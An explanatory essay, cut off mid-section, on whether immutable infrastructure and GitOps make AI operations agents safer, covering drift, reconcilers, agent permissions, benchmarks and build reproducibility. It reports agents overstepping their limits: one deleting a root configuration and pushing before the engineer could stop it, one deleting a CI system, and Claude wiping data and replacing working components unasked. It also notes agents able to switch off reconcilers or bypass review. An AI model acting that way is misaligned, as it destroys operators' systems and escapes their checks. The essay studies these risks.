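# Does immutable infrastructure make autonomous operations agents safer to deploy?

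## Changing servers in place, replacing them, and the agents that now do the work

Immutable infrastructure is a way of running computer services in which nobody edits a server once it is in use. To update a program, apply a security patch or change a single setting, engineers build a new server that already contains the change and discard the old one. The practice took shape around 2012 and 2013 because human administrators were repairing live machines in a hurry, forgetting what they had done, and ending up afraid to touch them.

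Operations agents now do some of those repairs. These are AI systems that monitor, diagnose or repair running services and can issue commands to them. An agent that can repair a service can also wreck it, and faster than an administrator could. Some argue that immutable infrastructure limits the damage, because if the agent can only propose a new version of the system, the usual tests will catch many of its mistakes and the team can discard the rest. This is plausible, but it depends on several separate guarantees that the term "immutable infrastructure" groups together, and some of them can hold without the others even for a very small change.

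### One setting, changed three ways

Suppose a web service runs on ten identical servers, each with a configuration file that limits it to 1,000 connections. Traffic has grown, the servers are rejecting connections, and somebody decides to raise the limit to 2,000.

The quickest way is for an engineer (or an agent) to log in to a server, change the number in the file and reload the web server program, which takes perhaps a minute. This is an in-place change, an edit made directly to a running system. The engineer then has to repeat it on the other nine servers, and if she is interrupted after the sixth, four servers still have the old cap. Unless she writes the new number down somewhere, the only record of it is on the servers she changed. The next server the company sets up will start with the old cap.

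She could instead edit a file that describes the servers. This is declarative configuration, a written description of the state a system should have, which software then brings about. The engineer changes 1,000 to 2,000 in the description, a colleague reads the edit, and a configuration tool such as Puppet or Chef checks each server against the description, finds the wrong number and corrects it. All ten servers now have the same cap, and the description records it. But the tool has changed each live server in place, as the engineer would have done by hand, so the servers still have whatever else has accumulated on them over the years.

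To replace the servers, the team needs an image, which is a fixed, versioned package of software from which servers or containers start. The engineer changes the number in the recipe for the image. The change then goes through a pipeline, the automated path of checks, builds and staged release that leads to production (the live system that customers use). The pipeline builds the new image, starts a test server from it and runs the tests. If they pass, it starts new servers, sends them a little traffic, then all of it, and shuts down the old ten. Nobody edits a running server. The old image stays in storage, so the team can start servers from it again if 2,000 connections per server overload the database behind them. Replacement takes time because the building and testing must finish before any extra users can connect.

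A server that people call immutable can still have many settings that can be edited while it runs, and an agent may well have access to them. Kief Morris, a consultant at Thoughtworks who described the pattern in *Immutable Server* (2013), recommends that settings which differ from server to server come from outside the image. A cloud platform can supply them when the server starts, or the server can fetch them from a central registry. If a team keeps its connection cap in such a registry, and its servers re-read the registry while they run, anyone with write access can change the cap on every live server without building a new image. Morris advises keeping these settings few and testing changes to them where feasible.

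### Declarative and immutable are different things

"Declarative" and "immutable" are separate properties, though people often treat them as one idea. A declarative file describes the result, while an imperative script lists the steps to carry out. Immutable infrastructure means replacing servers instead of editing them, and declarative files and imperative scripts are each used for both.

| | The running system gets edited | A new copy replaces it |
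|---|---|---|
| Imperative (a list of steps) | An engineer logs in and changes the connection cap by hand | A script starts servers from a new image, moves the traffic and deletes the old servers |
| Declarative (a description of the result) | Puppet finds the wrong cap on a live server and rewrites the line | A description names a new image, and Terraform or Kubernetes replaces what was running |

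Terraform causes most of the confusion, because it can fall in either cell of the bottom row. It is a widely used tool for describing servers, networks and databases in text files. Its "plan" command compares the description with the real resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. "Apply" makes those changes through the control plane, the interfaces (such as a cloud provider's API) through which people and programs create, change and delete infrastructure. "Destroy" deletes the resources that Terraform manages under that description, which it tracks in a record called a state file. Whether an edit leads to a replacement depends on which setting is changed. If you change the image of a virtual server on Amazon's cloud, Terraform will normally destroy the server and create another, but if you change its labels, Terraform updates the existing server. So you can't infer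 much about whether a company's servers are immutable from the fact that it uses Terraform.

Kubernetes relies more heavily on replacement. It runs containers, which are programs that start from images and share the host machine's operating system. The user declares a desired state, such as ten copies of version 42 of the web service, and a program called a reconciler repeatedly compares the running system with that description and corrects any differences. If a container dies, Kubernetes starts another, and if the description changes to version 43, it starts new containers and removes the old ones. Someone with enough permission can still open a command line inside a running container and edit files there, or change the stored description directly without a colleague reviewing it.

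GitOps is an attempt to keep a running system matched to its recorded description. The description is stored in version control, which keeps every past version of a file with its author and date, and a program called a reconciler applies each accepted version to the running system. If someone changes the running system directly, it no longer matches the description. This difference is called drift, and many teams set the reconciler to overwrite it.

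### From snowflakes to disposable servers

The terms "snowflake" and "phoenix" come from a small group of people, many of them at Thoughtworks. A snowflake is a server that has become unique through years of hand edits, and a phoenix is one that a team regularly destroys and rebuilds. *Phoenix Server* (2012), a short piece on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, argues that rebuilding a server from scratch removes unrecorded changes that tools like Puppet leave behind, because those tools re-apply only the settings they have been configured to manage. It recommends also correcting servers in place, which is usually faster and less disruptive.

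Morris's *Immutable Server* went further, arguing that a team that often rebuilds its servers gains little by updating them between rebuilds, and that each update risks introducing an untested change. He credits the name to a colleague, Ben Butler-Cole, and notes that Netflix already worked this way, partly because servers that start quickly from a finished image helped it scale and recover automatically. In May 2013, a month before Morris's piece, Thoughtworks (2013) put immutable or phoenix servers in the "Adopt" category of its review of industry techniques.

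The developer Chad Fowler introduced the broader term, "immutable infrastructure", ten days after Morris's article. In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, Fowler (2013) wrote that one of the things that scared him most as a developer and occasional administrator was a server that had run for ages. Someone fixes an outage by editing a configuration file, says "We'll put it back into Chef later," and goes to bed. Scheduled jobs appear that only one person understands. Eventually nobody dares to change or replace the machine. Fowler argued that most of these problems disappear if automation created the system and nobody has changed it since. His evidence was four months of moving in that direction at his company, 6Wunderkinder, and he called the idea a work in progress. He explained persuasively why servers go bad when tired people edit them by hand, but he didn't measure how much safer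 the alternative was.

O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure*, which credits Fowler with coining the term, notes that it has no rigorous definition. Fowler left room for exceptions. He said on an InfoQ panel that if a server does get changed, his team's rule is to mark it for disposal. A rule like that leaves room for break-glass access, which is emergency permission to bypass the normal path for changes, for a short time and with a log of what happened. An engineer may edit a live server to end an outage, as long as a clean server replaces it afterwards.

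Not everyone switched to replacing servers. In *From Push to Pull*, a talk about the networking company Cisco Meraki, Micham-Mooneyham (2023) said that teams replacing components have to manage churn, while teams updating them have to manage drift. Meraki had 405 physical servers in 2015 and was still updating its machines in place in 2023. This is understandable, since throwing away a physical server costs much more than throwing away a virtual one, which costs almost nothing. Fowler had said at the outset that his approach implied some kind of cloud.

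### What operations agents do, and what they may change

An operations agent works in four stages. It detects that something is wrong (errors are rising), locates the fault (the web servers, not the database), diagnoses the cause (the cap of 1,000 connections) and mitigates it (raise the cap, or add servers). The first three stages mostly require the ability to read logs and measurements. Mitigation requires the power to change the system, which may belong to the agent or to the person it reports to. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also separates these stages, with distinct agent types for incident triage, root cause analysis and mitigation.

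The goal is to hand all four to agents. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) reports Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first to every alarm and wake a human only when they are stuck. Tane has founded a company on this premise, but he doubts that most teams will do it. Hochstein writes that operations work consists of taking control actions to keep a system healthy, so an agent on call is a form of control automation, and the controller is perhaps the most complex kind of software that people have ever built.

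How much the agents may actually do varies by product, and in some cases by a single menu setting.

AWS Ops Agent, until recently called DevOps Agent, has been able to carry out repairs since 25 August 2026. Before that, it could investigate but not change anything. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps for reversing it, and that "nothing runs until you approve". Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested this three days after the release and examined the agent's permissions. AWS's ready-made set of permissions for these "operator-approved mutations", *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows nearly everything outside identity and credential management, but Takayama explains that it only sets an upper limit. For each approved action, the agent receives temporary credentials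 that cover that one operation, which must be on a list that AWS maintains. The agent also refuses to delete servers, storage or database tables, even when the permissions allow it and the operator has approved.

Takayama then broke a demonstration system in two ways. First, he removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent planned a repair but could not carry it out because the required operation was not on the supported list. In the second test, the servers had lost their route to the internet. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. Two faults in an AWS demo provide little evidence of reliability, but they show that the controls worked and that they can block good repairs as well as bad ones.

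Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can go further. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) According to Microsoft, it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, except deletions and commands that touch the store of passwords and keys. It starts with read-only permission, and customers can grant more. Microsoft's examples of what it can then do include restarting an application, resizing a server and, more surprisingly, creating a role assignment, which is how Azure grants access.

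The agent's "run mode" determines whether it asks before acting. In Review mode, a human approves each infrastructure change, and in Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar cases alone. The defaults don't quite match this advice, because the agent starts in Review but its incident response plans, the instructions it follows when an alarm fires, start in Autonomous. If a customer grants write permissions and doesn't change that setting, the agent will make changes without asking.

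AWS has also published a walkthrough in which the agent does not make the repair itself. The repair plan goes to a coding agent called Kiro, which edits the application's code or its CloudFormation template (Amazon's counterpart to a Terraform description). Kiro then opens a pull request, a proposed edit that a developer reviews. If the developer accepts it, the pipeline deploys it.

AWS and Azure are two of many vendors. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, lists AI products from Datadog, New Relic, Grafana, PagerDuty and others, and reports that 62% of organisations have started implementing AI. But the AWS and Azure products cover the full range, from agents that only draft a change, to agents that act on approval, to agents that act alone.

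In the table's terms, restarting an application, resizing a server and adding a network route are all imperative, in-place changes. The agent makes them through the control plane instead of logging in to a machine, but it is still editing the running system. If the company describes its network in Terraform, the new route is drift. Only the pull-request design resembles what advocates of immutable infrastructure want, and even there CloudFormation may carry out the accepted change by updating something in place. So even if a company rebuilds all its servers from images, an agent in Autonomous mode can bypass that process.

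### The claim, in five premises

Charity Majors, co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, makes a recent case for immutable infrastructure in *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code* (2026). She sums up its lesson as "mutability is the enemy of understanding". She argues that systems people edit in place fail in ways that are hard to diagnose and reproduce, because nobody knows what has happened to them. Honeycomb kills the oldest machine in one of its data systems every Tuesday at noon, so that replacement is routine by the time it's needed. Majors was writing about AI-written code, not operations agents, but her argument is easy to extend to them. If hand edits by a few administrators were enough to make servers incomprehensible, an agent that makes hundreds of edits should make the problem worse, and replacing servers instead of editing them should still solve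 it.

For that cure to make an operations agent safer, five things need to be true.

1. Every change leaves a record, and people or programs can check it before it takes effect. The record alone is nothing special, since Azure's agent also logs each command with its trigger and its result. What the pipeline adds is a chance to say no beforehand, plus a description from which the team can rebuild the system.

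2. What the team tested is what runs. Morris's argument was that servers from the same image are consistent with one another. The engineers behind Thoughtworks' *Rethinking building on the cloud*, who replace every server at each upgrade, give certainty about a new server's state as the main benefit. Whether a server in a known state will behave in production as it did in the test is a further question. Our test server accepted 2,000 connections, but probably not from 2,000 real customers.

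3. The team can withdraw a bad change whole. The ideal is atomic rollback, a return to an earlier version that happens completely or not at all. Where that is impossible, the team has to fall back on compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one that nobody can reverse, such as refunding a customer whom the system charged twice.

4. What matters lies within what the team withdraws. Old images bring back old software. They don't bring back persistent state, which is data that must outlive the server using it, such as databases, storage volumes and backups. Morris saw the problem in 2013: "If servers are disposable, the data that lives on them often is not." His solution was to keep the data somewhere else, on detachable storage or in a database service. That protects it when a server goes away, but it also puts it beyond the reach of a rollback.

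5. A mistake reaches no further than an in-place mistake would. The blast radius of an action is the set of services, machines or data that it can harm. A typing error on one server harms, in the first instance, one server. The same error in an image will reach all ten if the tests miss it, and an agent that can run Terraform's "destroy" may be able to delete the servers, the network and the database together.

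A company can satisfy some of these and fail the others. For example, it might have a complete record of a change, including the reviewer's name, and still lose its customer database because of that change.

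## Configuration drift: when the running system no longer matches its description

Drift undermines the first premise, that every change leaves a record and can be checked beforehand. It includes settings that differ from the recorded description and anything in the running system that the description should cover but omits. A server that accepts 2,000 connections when the description specifies 1,000 has drifted, even if 2,000 is the better number.

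A system can match its description exactly and still be down. Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* describes a case from June 2026. The company kept the description of its Kubernetes cluster in Git, a version-control system, and a reconciler called Flux applied whatever was there. While investigating a failed deployment, an AI coding agent found two blocks of configuration with the same name and decided that one was redundant. It deleted the block and pushed the edit before the engineer could stop it. The block was the root configuration, which listed everything else in the cluster, and the team had set Flux to delete anything that was no longer in Git, so production went down.

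Flux correctly applied a description that was itself wrong, so this was not drift. Because the mistake was a commit (a recorded edit), the engineer could revert it, and production was back about 11 minutes after he noticed. But nothing checked the agent's change before Flux applied it, because the agent could push straight to the files that Flux was following.

HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes an unrecorded mistake from around the same time. While waiting to take off from Heathrow, the author gave an agent access to a production cluster through kubectl, Kubernetes' command-line tool. The agent deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code. With no commit to revert, he spent half the flight to San Francisco rebuilding it, asking colleagues to send credentials over WhatsApp. These are two anecdotes about different failures, and HelixML sells a product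 for agents that work through Git. Still, the difference between minutes and hours fits the first premise.

### Divergence, convergence and congruence

Administrators were arguing about drift long before there were AI agents. In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) sorted the ways of managing servers into three patterns and gave a quick test for each.

Divergence means live servers drift away from any common baseline. You can detect it by asking staff how they change a production server, how they get the same change into newly built servers, and how they apply it to servers that were switched off at the time. If the answers differ, the servers are probably diverging.

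Convergence means that a tool repeatedly corrects servers towards a desired state, usually by checking a limited set of files. Puppet did this with the connection cap. If the staff say their tool manages a few hundred files, they are probably using convergence, and the rest of each disk may contain anything.

Congruence means that every server's disk, apart from user data, fully matches a complete description of it. The test is how the staff would rebuild their oldest and most complicated machine if someone destroyed it. In a congruent shop, a program replays years of administrators' work in about an hour, unattended, and only the user data comes from a backup.

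Traugott and Brown's main argument for congruence was that order matters. They predicted that the cheapest way to keep two servers identical is always to make the same changes in the same order on both, though many administrators at the time saw ordering as a constraint that good tools should avoid. Order matters because changes interact. Software packages can overlap, so that installing them in a different order produces a different machine, even when neither package lists the other as a requirement. The management tool also runs on the machine it is changing. If new configuration files arrive before the version of the tool that can read them, the tool stops working, perhaps on hundreds of machines, and staff can no longer use it to repair them. A successful test on one server is therefore good evidence about another only if both have the same history. Nobody can tell whether a currently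 harmless difference in an unmanaged file will break a later change.

Mark Burgess, who created the convergence tool CFEngine, held the opposite view. His *Computer Immunology* (1998) argued that computers would need to heal themselves as living things do. *Testable System Administration* (Burgess, 2011) compared wiping and reinstalling a faulty machine to demolishing a building because a lightbulb needs changing. It argued that instructions that assume a known starting point fail as soon as something unexpected happens, whereas a tool that works from the desired result can start from any state. If each setting is independent of the others, the order of repairs doesn't matter and repeating them does no harm.

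The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Burgess admits that real systems satisfy it only partly, because packages tie settings together. Traugott and Brown concede that convergence is much better than divergence, and that it repairs deviations more readily than pure congruence because the tool detects them itself. Both sides had little evidence beyond experience, and each was defending its own tool.

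Immutable infrastructure avoids most of this dispute. The installation steps run only once, when the pipeline builds the image, so all the servers share one history and start out congruent. For the settings in the description, a reconciler can then do roughly what Burgess wanted. A server can still drift after it starts, until another replaces it.

### Fifty servers over a year

How much replacement helps depends on how often servers are replaced and how often agents make unrecorded edits. Suppose a company has 50 servers, and each has a 1% chance per week of receiving an unrecorded edit from an agent. Each server then has a 0.99^52, or about 59%, chance of going a year without one. So after a year, about 30 servers still match their original build and about 20 have drifted, probably in different ways.

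If the company replaces every server once a week, the agent still makes about 26 unrecorded edits a year, but none lasts longer than a week. The expected number of drifted servers is zero just after a replacement and rises to 0.5 by the next one.

If a busier agent raised the drift rate to 10% of servers per week, almost every server would drift within a year without replacement. Weekly replacement would still leave up to 5 drifted servers at a time. To get back to 0.5, the company would have to replace every server about every 16 hours.

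Replacing a server removes good edits along with bad ones. If one of those 26 edits was keeping the service up, the fault returns with the new server. Replacement also removes only what is on the servers, so the network route that AWS's agent added in Takayama's test would remain however many servers were replaced.

### Why agents may cause drift faster than people

No one seems to have measured well how much drift agents cause. In *Agentic AI is reintroducing ClickOps*, Dortort guesses that a person making manual changes might cause a handful of drift events a week, while an agent responding to live signals could cause dozens an hour. ("ClickOps" means changing infrastructure through web consoles and one-off commands.) He gives no data, but agents could plausibly cause more drift than people do.

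Agents get many more opportunities to cause drift. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents looked after a live Kubernetes application while about sixty faults arrived over an hour. The test harness started the agent every two minutes, which gave it about 45 chances to change something in a 90-minute run. The agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. A failed repair can still leave behind an edit that adds to drift.

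Agents also tend to forget. In SRE-Marathon, each two-minute session is a new process that inherits only a workspace of saved notes. Other agents lack even that. *The Long Game*, a post from the computer systems research group SIGOPS, describes two leading designs that start every task from scratch. An engineer who makes a hasty edit might remember to document it days later, but an agent that starts afresh without a note of the edit won't remember making it.

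The usual tests also don't reward agents for recording their fixes. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems on live systems that they could change with kubectl. An automatic check then determined whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy. Agents passed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the time, depending on the agent and the model. The check doesn't cover whether the agent recorded its fix, so a developer who tunes an agent to do well on it gains nothing by teaching the agent to keep a record.

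Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at a major cloud provider for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* and found that engineers bypass Terraform when responding to incidents, tuning performance or debugging, because direct changes are quicker. Drift arises when nobody copies those changes back into the description. Operations agents spend most of their time on these same tasks.

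### When a reconciler undoes the agent's repair

One remedy for drift is to have a reconciler revert every unrecorded edit. Suppose the description gives a web service too little memory, so its containers keep crashing, and an agent has permission to edit the cluster directly.

1. The agent finds the cause and raises the memory limit with kubectl. Kubernetes starts new containers, which stay up. The alarm clears, the agent reports success, and its session ends.
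2. The reconciler makes its next comparison, which happens every ten minutes in an example from Flux's documentation. It finds a memory limit that differs from the one in Git and restores the old one.
3. The containers start crashing again and the alarm fires.
4. A new session starts with no memory of the last one. The agent reaches the same diagnosis and raises the limit again.

If the agent needs two minutes each time, the service is down for two minutes in every ten until a human steps in.

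Bell (2026) reports a case of this in *When AI Agents Touch Real Infrastructure*, a talk about his experiments with unsupervised agents. An agent and a GitOps controller (a reconciler) entered an endless cycle of fixing and reverting. The slides for an earlier talk, *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, identify the controller as Argo CD, a common alternative to Flux. In those slides, Bell attributes the problem to agents' lack of memory, which means they can repeat the same mistake.

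The reconciler's speed affects whether an agent sees its fix undone. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, its self-healing feature waits five seconds by default before trying to restore the described state, so the agent may still be watching when its fix disappears. With a ten-minute interval, the fix will pass any check the agent makes immediately afterwards. But self-healing is off by default in Argo CD, and without it the agent's edit can last until somebody commits a change to the description, possibly days later and for an unrelated reason.

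The same loop can occur without any AI. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes one between Flux and an autoscaler, a program that adjusts the number of copies of a service to match demand. The description specified many more copies than the autoscaler calculated were needed. Whenever Flux restored the higher number, the cluster ran out of room and added a machine. The autoscaler then removed the extra copies, and the new machine shut down. The cycle repeated at every interval until it became a serious incident. Traugott and Brown had already listed two independent automatic agents changing one host as a cause of divergence.

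Flux now lets teams exempt fields from correction. A team could exempt the memory limit and leave it to the agent, which would end the loop. But the first premise would then no longer hold for that field, because Git would not reliably record the limit and editing it in Git might have no effect.

The hardest case is an emergency fix that the service needs. Suppose version 43 of the web service crashes when deployed, and the agent uses kubectl's rollback command to return to version 42. Git still names the broken version, as HelixML points out, so an active reconciler will bring version 43 back. *Evaluation of cfengine's immunity model of system maintenance* says that automatic repair never makes a system's state worse, but "worse" there means further from the ideal state that someone has defined, which in this case is the version that crashes.

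GitLab's *Incident Response* tells engineers to suspend Flux, patch the cluster, and turn Flux back on after the incident. It warns that other controllers may still interfere. The procedure works as long as somebody puts the fix into Git before turning Flux back on; otherwise Flux reverts the patch and the outage starts again. An agent with permission to suspend Flux (a kind of break-glass access) could follow the same steps, but a reconciler does little to restrain an agent that can switch it off.

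HelixML now avoids the conflict by having its agent open pull requests instead. When an alarm warned that a disk would fill within four days, the agent proposed a one-line change to enlarge it, a human accepted the change, and Flux applied it. The company admits that if the disk were going to fill in 20 minutes, there probably wouldn't be time for a review.

### Agents that detect drift or write it back

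If agents sometimes have to edit first, somebody must find their edits afterwards and copy the good ones into the description. Terraform's plan command can help, but most of the differences it lists may be harmless. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, introduced 62 unrecorded changes into a test environment on AWS, of which 34 were routine autoscaling and only 8 affected security. His tool, tfdrift, ranks changes by fixed rules, without AI. It cut the 62 alerts to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes. (The paper calls this 94%, but 7 out of 8 is 87.5%.)

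An agent that looks for drift also has to cope with faulty tools. If a command returns an empty log, the service may have logged nothing or the command may be broken. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between an agent that checks each item in the description and another that devises ways to test it. The first agent needs two different tests before it can reach a conclusion. When one tool returned nothing and the agents weren't told it was broken, this pair completed 50.0% of tasks, against 27.3% for a single standard agent. With all tools working, the figures were 43.8% and 28.0%. RIVA oddly did better with a broken tool, which makes the averages hard to trust. More importantly, the tasks were general fault-finding problems from an existing benchmark, so the experiment didn't test drift detection directly.

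Yang and colleagues built an agent, NSync, that writes drift back into Terraform. Terraform's plan command cannot detect a resource that someone created outside Terraform, such as a new server. But every change to the cloud passes through the provider's API, and AWS logs those calls. NSync reads the log, discards changes that later calls cancelled out, infers what the person or program was trying to do, and edits the Terraform files to match. It does not test its edits by applying them to the live system.

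NSync was tested on 372 cases of drift across five Terraform projects, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It produced a correct edit at least once in three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent using the same model. On a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt figures matter more for unattended use, because a company with real drift has no known correct answer to help it choose among three attempts. A newer model would probably do better.

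Terraform's plan proposes to undo whatever differs from the description, and the general-purpose agent sometimes wrongly concluded that undoing the change was the correct repair. That mistake would be dangerous after an emergency. NSync does the opposite and keeps every change. If an agent opened a firewall port while debugging and forgot to close it, NSync would add the open port to the description. Yang and colleagues leave telling wanted drift from unwanted drift to future work. This is arguably the main problem, since neither the log nor the description shows whether a change was a good idea.

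An agent that has just made a repair has an easier job than NSync, because it already has the details of what it changed and only has to edit the file correctly. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, tested this step alone on 83 small changes to Kubernetes files, with five runs of each. When Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the whole file, 405 of the 415 results were correct. The ten failures were spread over six tasks, each of which succeeded on other runs. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 2.4% right.

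Asking Sonnet for only the lines to change was worse. A strict patching program rejected nearly all of its edits, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A more tolerant program accepted 96% of them but misapplied 14% of those, changing the wrong place or damaging a neighbouring setting without an error message. In Davineni's solution, the model names only the resource, the field and the new value, and ordinary code replaces just those characters in the file. This was correct in all 415 runs, as expected, because the model never edits the file itself. About 80 of the 83 tasks involved the same file, so the exact percentages may not apply to other companies' files.

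The silent errors are the most worrying. Once somebody commits a misplaced edit, it becomes part of the description and no longer counts as drift. Flux will then apply it, just as it applied the deletion at Blended Labs.

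## Reproducibility: whether a change tested in a copy behaves the same in production

A misplaced edit like the ones in Davineni's experiment does no harm if a test catches it before Flux applies it. Catching it depends on the second premise, that production runs what the team tested. This is easy to satisfy if the test and production servers start from the same image.

Every change to an image requires a rebuild, which can introduce other changes because the build recipe usually downloads some of the software. When an agent raises the connection cap from 1,000 to 2,000, the new image also contains any downloaded software that has changed since the last build. If the test server then crashes, the agent may well blame the cap even if other software caused it. If the agent builds its own copy of production to experiment on, that copy may not match the production servers.

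### Same description, same versions, same bits

Docker is the best-known tool for building container images, which it builds from recipes called Dockerfiles. To test how reliably Dockerfiles reproduce a build, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. They judged the results by several standards, which reduce to three.

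The loosest is that the same description still produces an image. This worked for 3,836 of the builds, or 72%.

A stricter standard requires the new image to contain the same software at the same versions. The researchers could compare package lists for 1,096 rebuilt images and their originals, and only 70 matched completely. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

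The strictest standard of reproducibility is that a rebuilt image matches its original bit for bit. Engineers check this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that change if any bit does. None of the rebuilt images had the same hash as its original. Even when labels such as dates were ignored, only four matched their originals in every file.

Two years of new releases explain only part of this. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built images from 1,123 GitHub projects twice on the same platform, and only 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 pairs match. The rest still differed, often in installation logs and leftover caches. In one small example, Solarin made a Python image reproducible by naming the exact base image and library version and setting the build clock to a fixed time. But Malka and colleagues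 found that whether projects followed the usual advice, including naming exact versions, explained little of the variation between them.

For rehearsing a repair, a copy with the same versions and settings is probably enough most of the time. A different date in an installation log, for example, won't affect whether a server can handle 2,000 connections. A bit-for-bit identical copy is still useful because it is easy to check by comparing hashes, and if they match, no one has to decide which differences matter.

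### How Nix turns a recipe into a path

Nix is a package manager, a tool that builds and installs software, and it takes the build inputs much more seriously than Docker does. It keeps each package in its own directory, and it works out the directory's name from everything that goes into the build. In outline, following Nix's *Input-addressing derivation outputs* and Nix's *Complete Store Path Calculation*, it does this as follows:

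1. Nix writes out the full recipe, including the source code's hash, the build script, the settings, and a hash for each dependency, which it has computed in the same way from that dependency's recipe.
2. It computes a hash of this text.
3. It combines that hash with the package's name and the location of the store (normally /nix/store), and hashes the combination.
4. It shortens the result to 160 bits, writes them as 32 letters and digits, and puts the package's name on the end.

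The resulting path looks like /nix/store/2m732xrk...-apache-2.2.3 (hash shortened here). Since each recipe includes the hashes of its dependencies, changing the encryption library that Apache uses gives Apache a new path, even if nobody has edited Apache's own recipe. The new build goes into a new directory and leaves the old one unchanged.

Dolstra and Hemel, in *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, extended the scheme to a whole operating system, NixOS, by treating configuration files as packages. If our connection cap were in such a file, changing it to 2,000 would give new paths to the file and to anything built with a reference to it. The web server program would keep its old path. A reviewer could compare the paths before and after the agent's edit and see that it had changed the cap but not, say, the encryption library.

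The path Nix gives a package identifies the recipe used to build it, so Nix can calculate the path before the build starts. Two machines can follow the same recipe and store different bits under the same path, for example because the compiler wrote the date into the program.

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection, taken between 2017 and 2023, and compared each result with the one Nix's own build system had produced at the time. More than 99% still built. The share that were identical bit for bit ranged from 69% to 91% and generally rose over time, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020. The drop happened because an update to pip, Python's package installer, had changed how it compiled files, and only 6% of Python packages came out identical.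 Of the mismatched packages the researchers could analyse, about 15% contained a build date.

These are rates for packages, so they aren't directly comparable with the Docker rates for whole images. If a server had 100 packages and each had an independent 91% chance of matching, all 100 would match about once in 12,000 attempts. (Real packages aren't independent, and those in Nix's minimal installation image do better, at over 95%.)

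A longer study, *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026), found that Nix's bit-for-bit reproducibility rate rose from 35% in 2015 to 93% in 2024. Nix was already hashing inputs in 2015, so something else must have improved, probably including the compilers and other build tools. The Linux distribution Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (May 2026) that it would block new packages from its testing version if it could not reproduce them.

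In the longer study, some builds that had once worked later failed, even though Nix had specified the entire software environment. The researchers examined 179 that failed on every attempt. The date caused 44 of these failures, including one in a test that used a security certificate that had expired in November 2021. Permissions caused another 40, a different Linux kernel caused 24, and the hardware caused 18. One calculation gave 0.9272952180016122 on a newer processor, but the test expected the last digit to be 3. Other builds failed and then passed when retried without changes, mostly because of unreliable tests.

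Even with software pinned this thoroughly, a build's result can depend on which machine runs it and when. The high success rate also relied on Nix's public store of prebuilt packages. If every dependency had to be built from source, an average of 36% of packages in 18 of the 29 snapshots would have failed because a dependency failed, although retries would have fixed more than half of these. A team that wants to recreate last year's server should keep last year's image as well as the recipe.

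### A copy that the agent can break

With a good enough description of a system, an agent can create a second copy, try a repair there, run the tests and delete the copy. A repair that wipes a disk damages only the copy. If the repair works, the team can deploy the same image to production.

In 2026, Kief Morris, who wrote *Immutable Server*, described on his website, Infrastructure as Code, how he used Claude to build the AWS infrastructure for a personal installation of OpenClaw, an AI assistant. Morris uses the term "vibe infrastructure engineering" for giving Claude the credentials and letting it issue AWS commands until it succeeds. With this approach, Claude needed several tries to find commands that worked, and it wiped out data and application settings. Asked for a minor change, it replaced a sound part of the system with something slower and less reliable. It also began building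 a connection to Slack, which OpenClaw already had. Morris compares Claude to an old-school administrator who likes to build everything by hand.

Because the infrastructure was described in code, Claude could modify the existing description instead of working everything out again for each change. When Morris moved to a new AWS account, he had Claude copy the relevant parts of the old description, and he thinks starting from a specification or an export of the existing resources would have taken much longer. He can also check the code before deploying it and create a disposable replica for stress tests and simulated attacks. If he still breaks production, he can rebuild it quickly, provided he has also automated preserving his data and settings.

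This is one experienced engineer's account of a personal project, and he didn't count errors with and without code. Some of the benefit seems to have come from giving Claude an example to follow, not from replicas. Code alone would not have saved the data that Claude wiped. An agent with a good description of the infrastructure and credentials to production can still change production without testing in a copy first. Morris himself says that infrastructure code isn't enough to make agents as reliable as he needs.

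### GuardedAct: rehearsing repairs on stubs

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system in which the agent can't skip testing a repair in a simulated copy. The copy and an automatic gate sit between the language model that proposes repairs and the system that receives them.

The copy is very crude. It consists of stubs, simple stand-ins for the real services, which are connected in the same pattern and replay each service's last five minutes of measurements. GuardedAct applies the proposed repair to one stub and calculates how delays and errors would spread through the others over 60 simulated seconds. It then calculates the repair's blast radius, B. For each service within three steps of the target, it multiplies the service's traffic (on a scale from 0 to 1) by the fraction of the simulation that the service spends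 degraded, and adds up the results. A service counts as degraded if its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

The gate combines this with how easily the repair can be undone, and calls the result rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B/Bmax)(1 − r)

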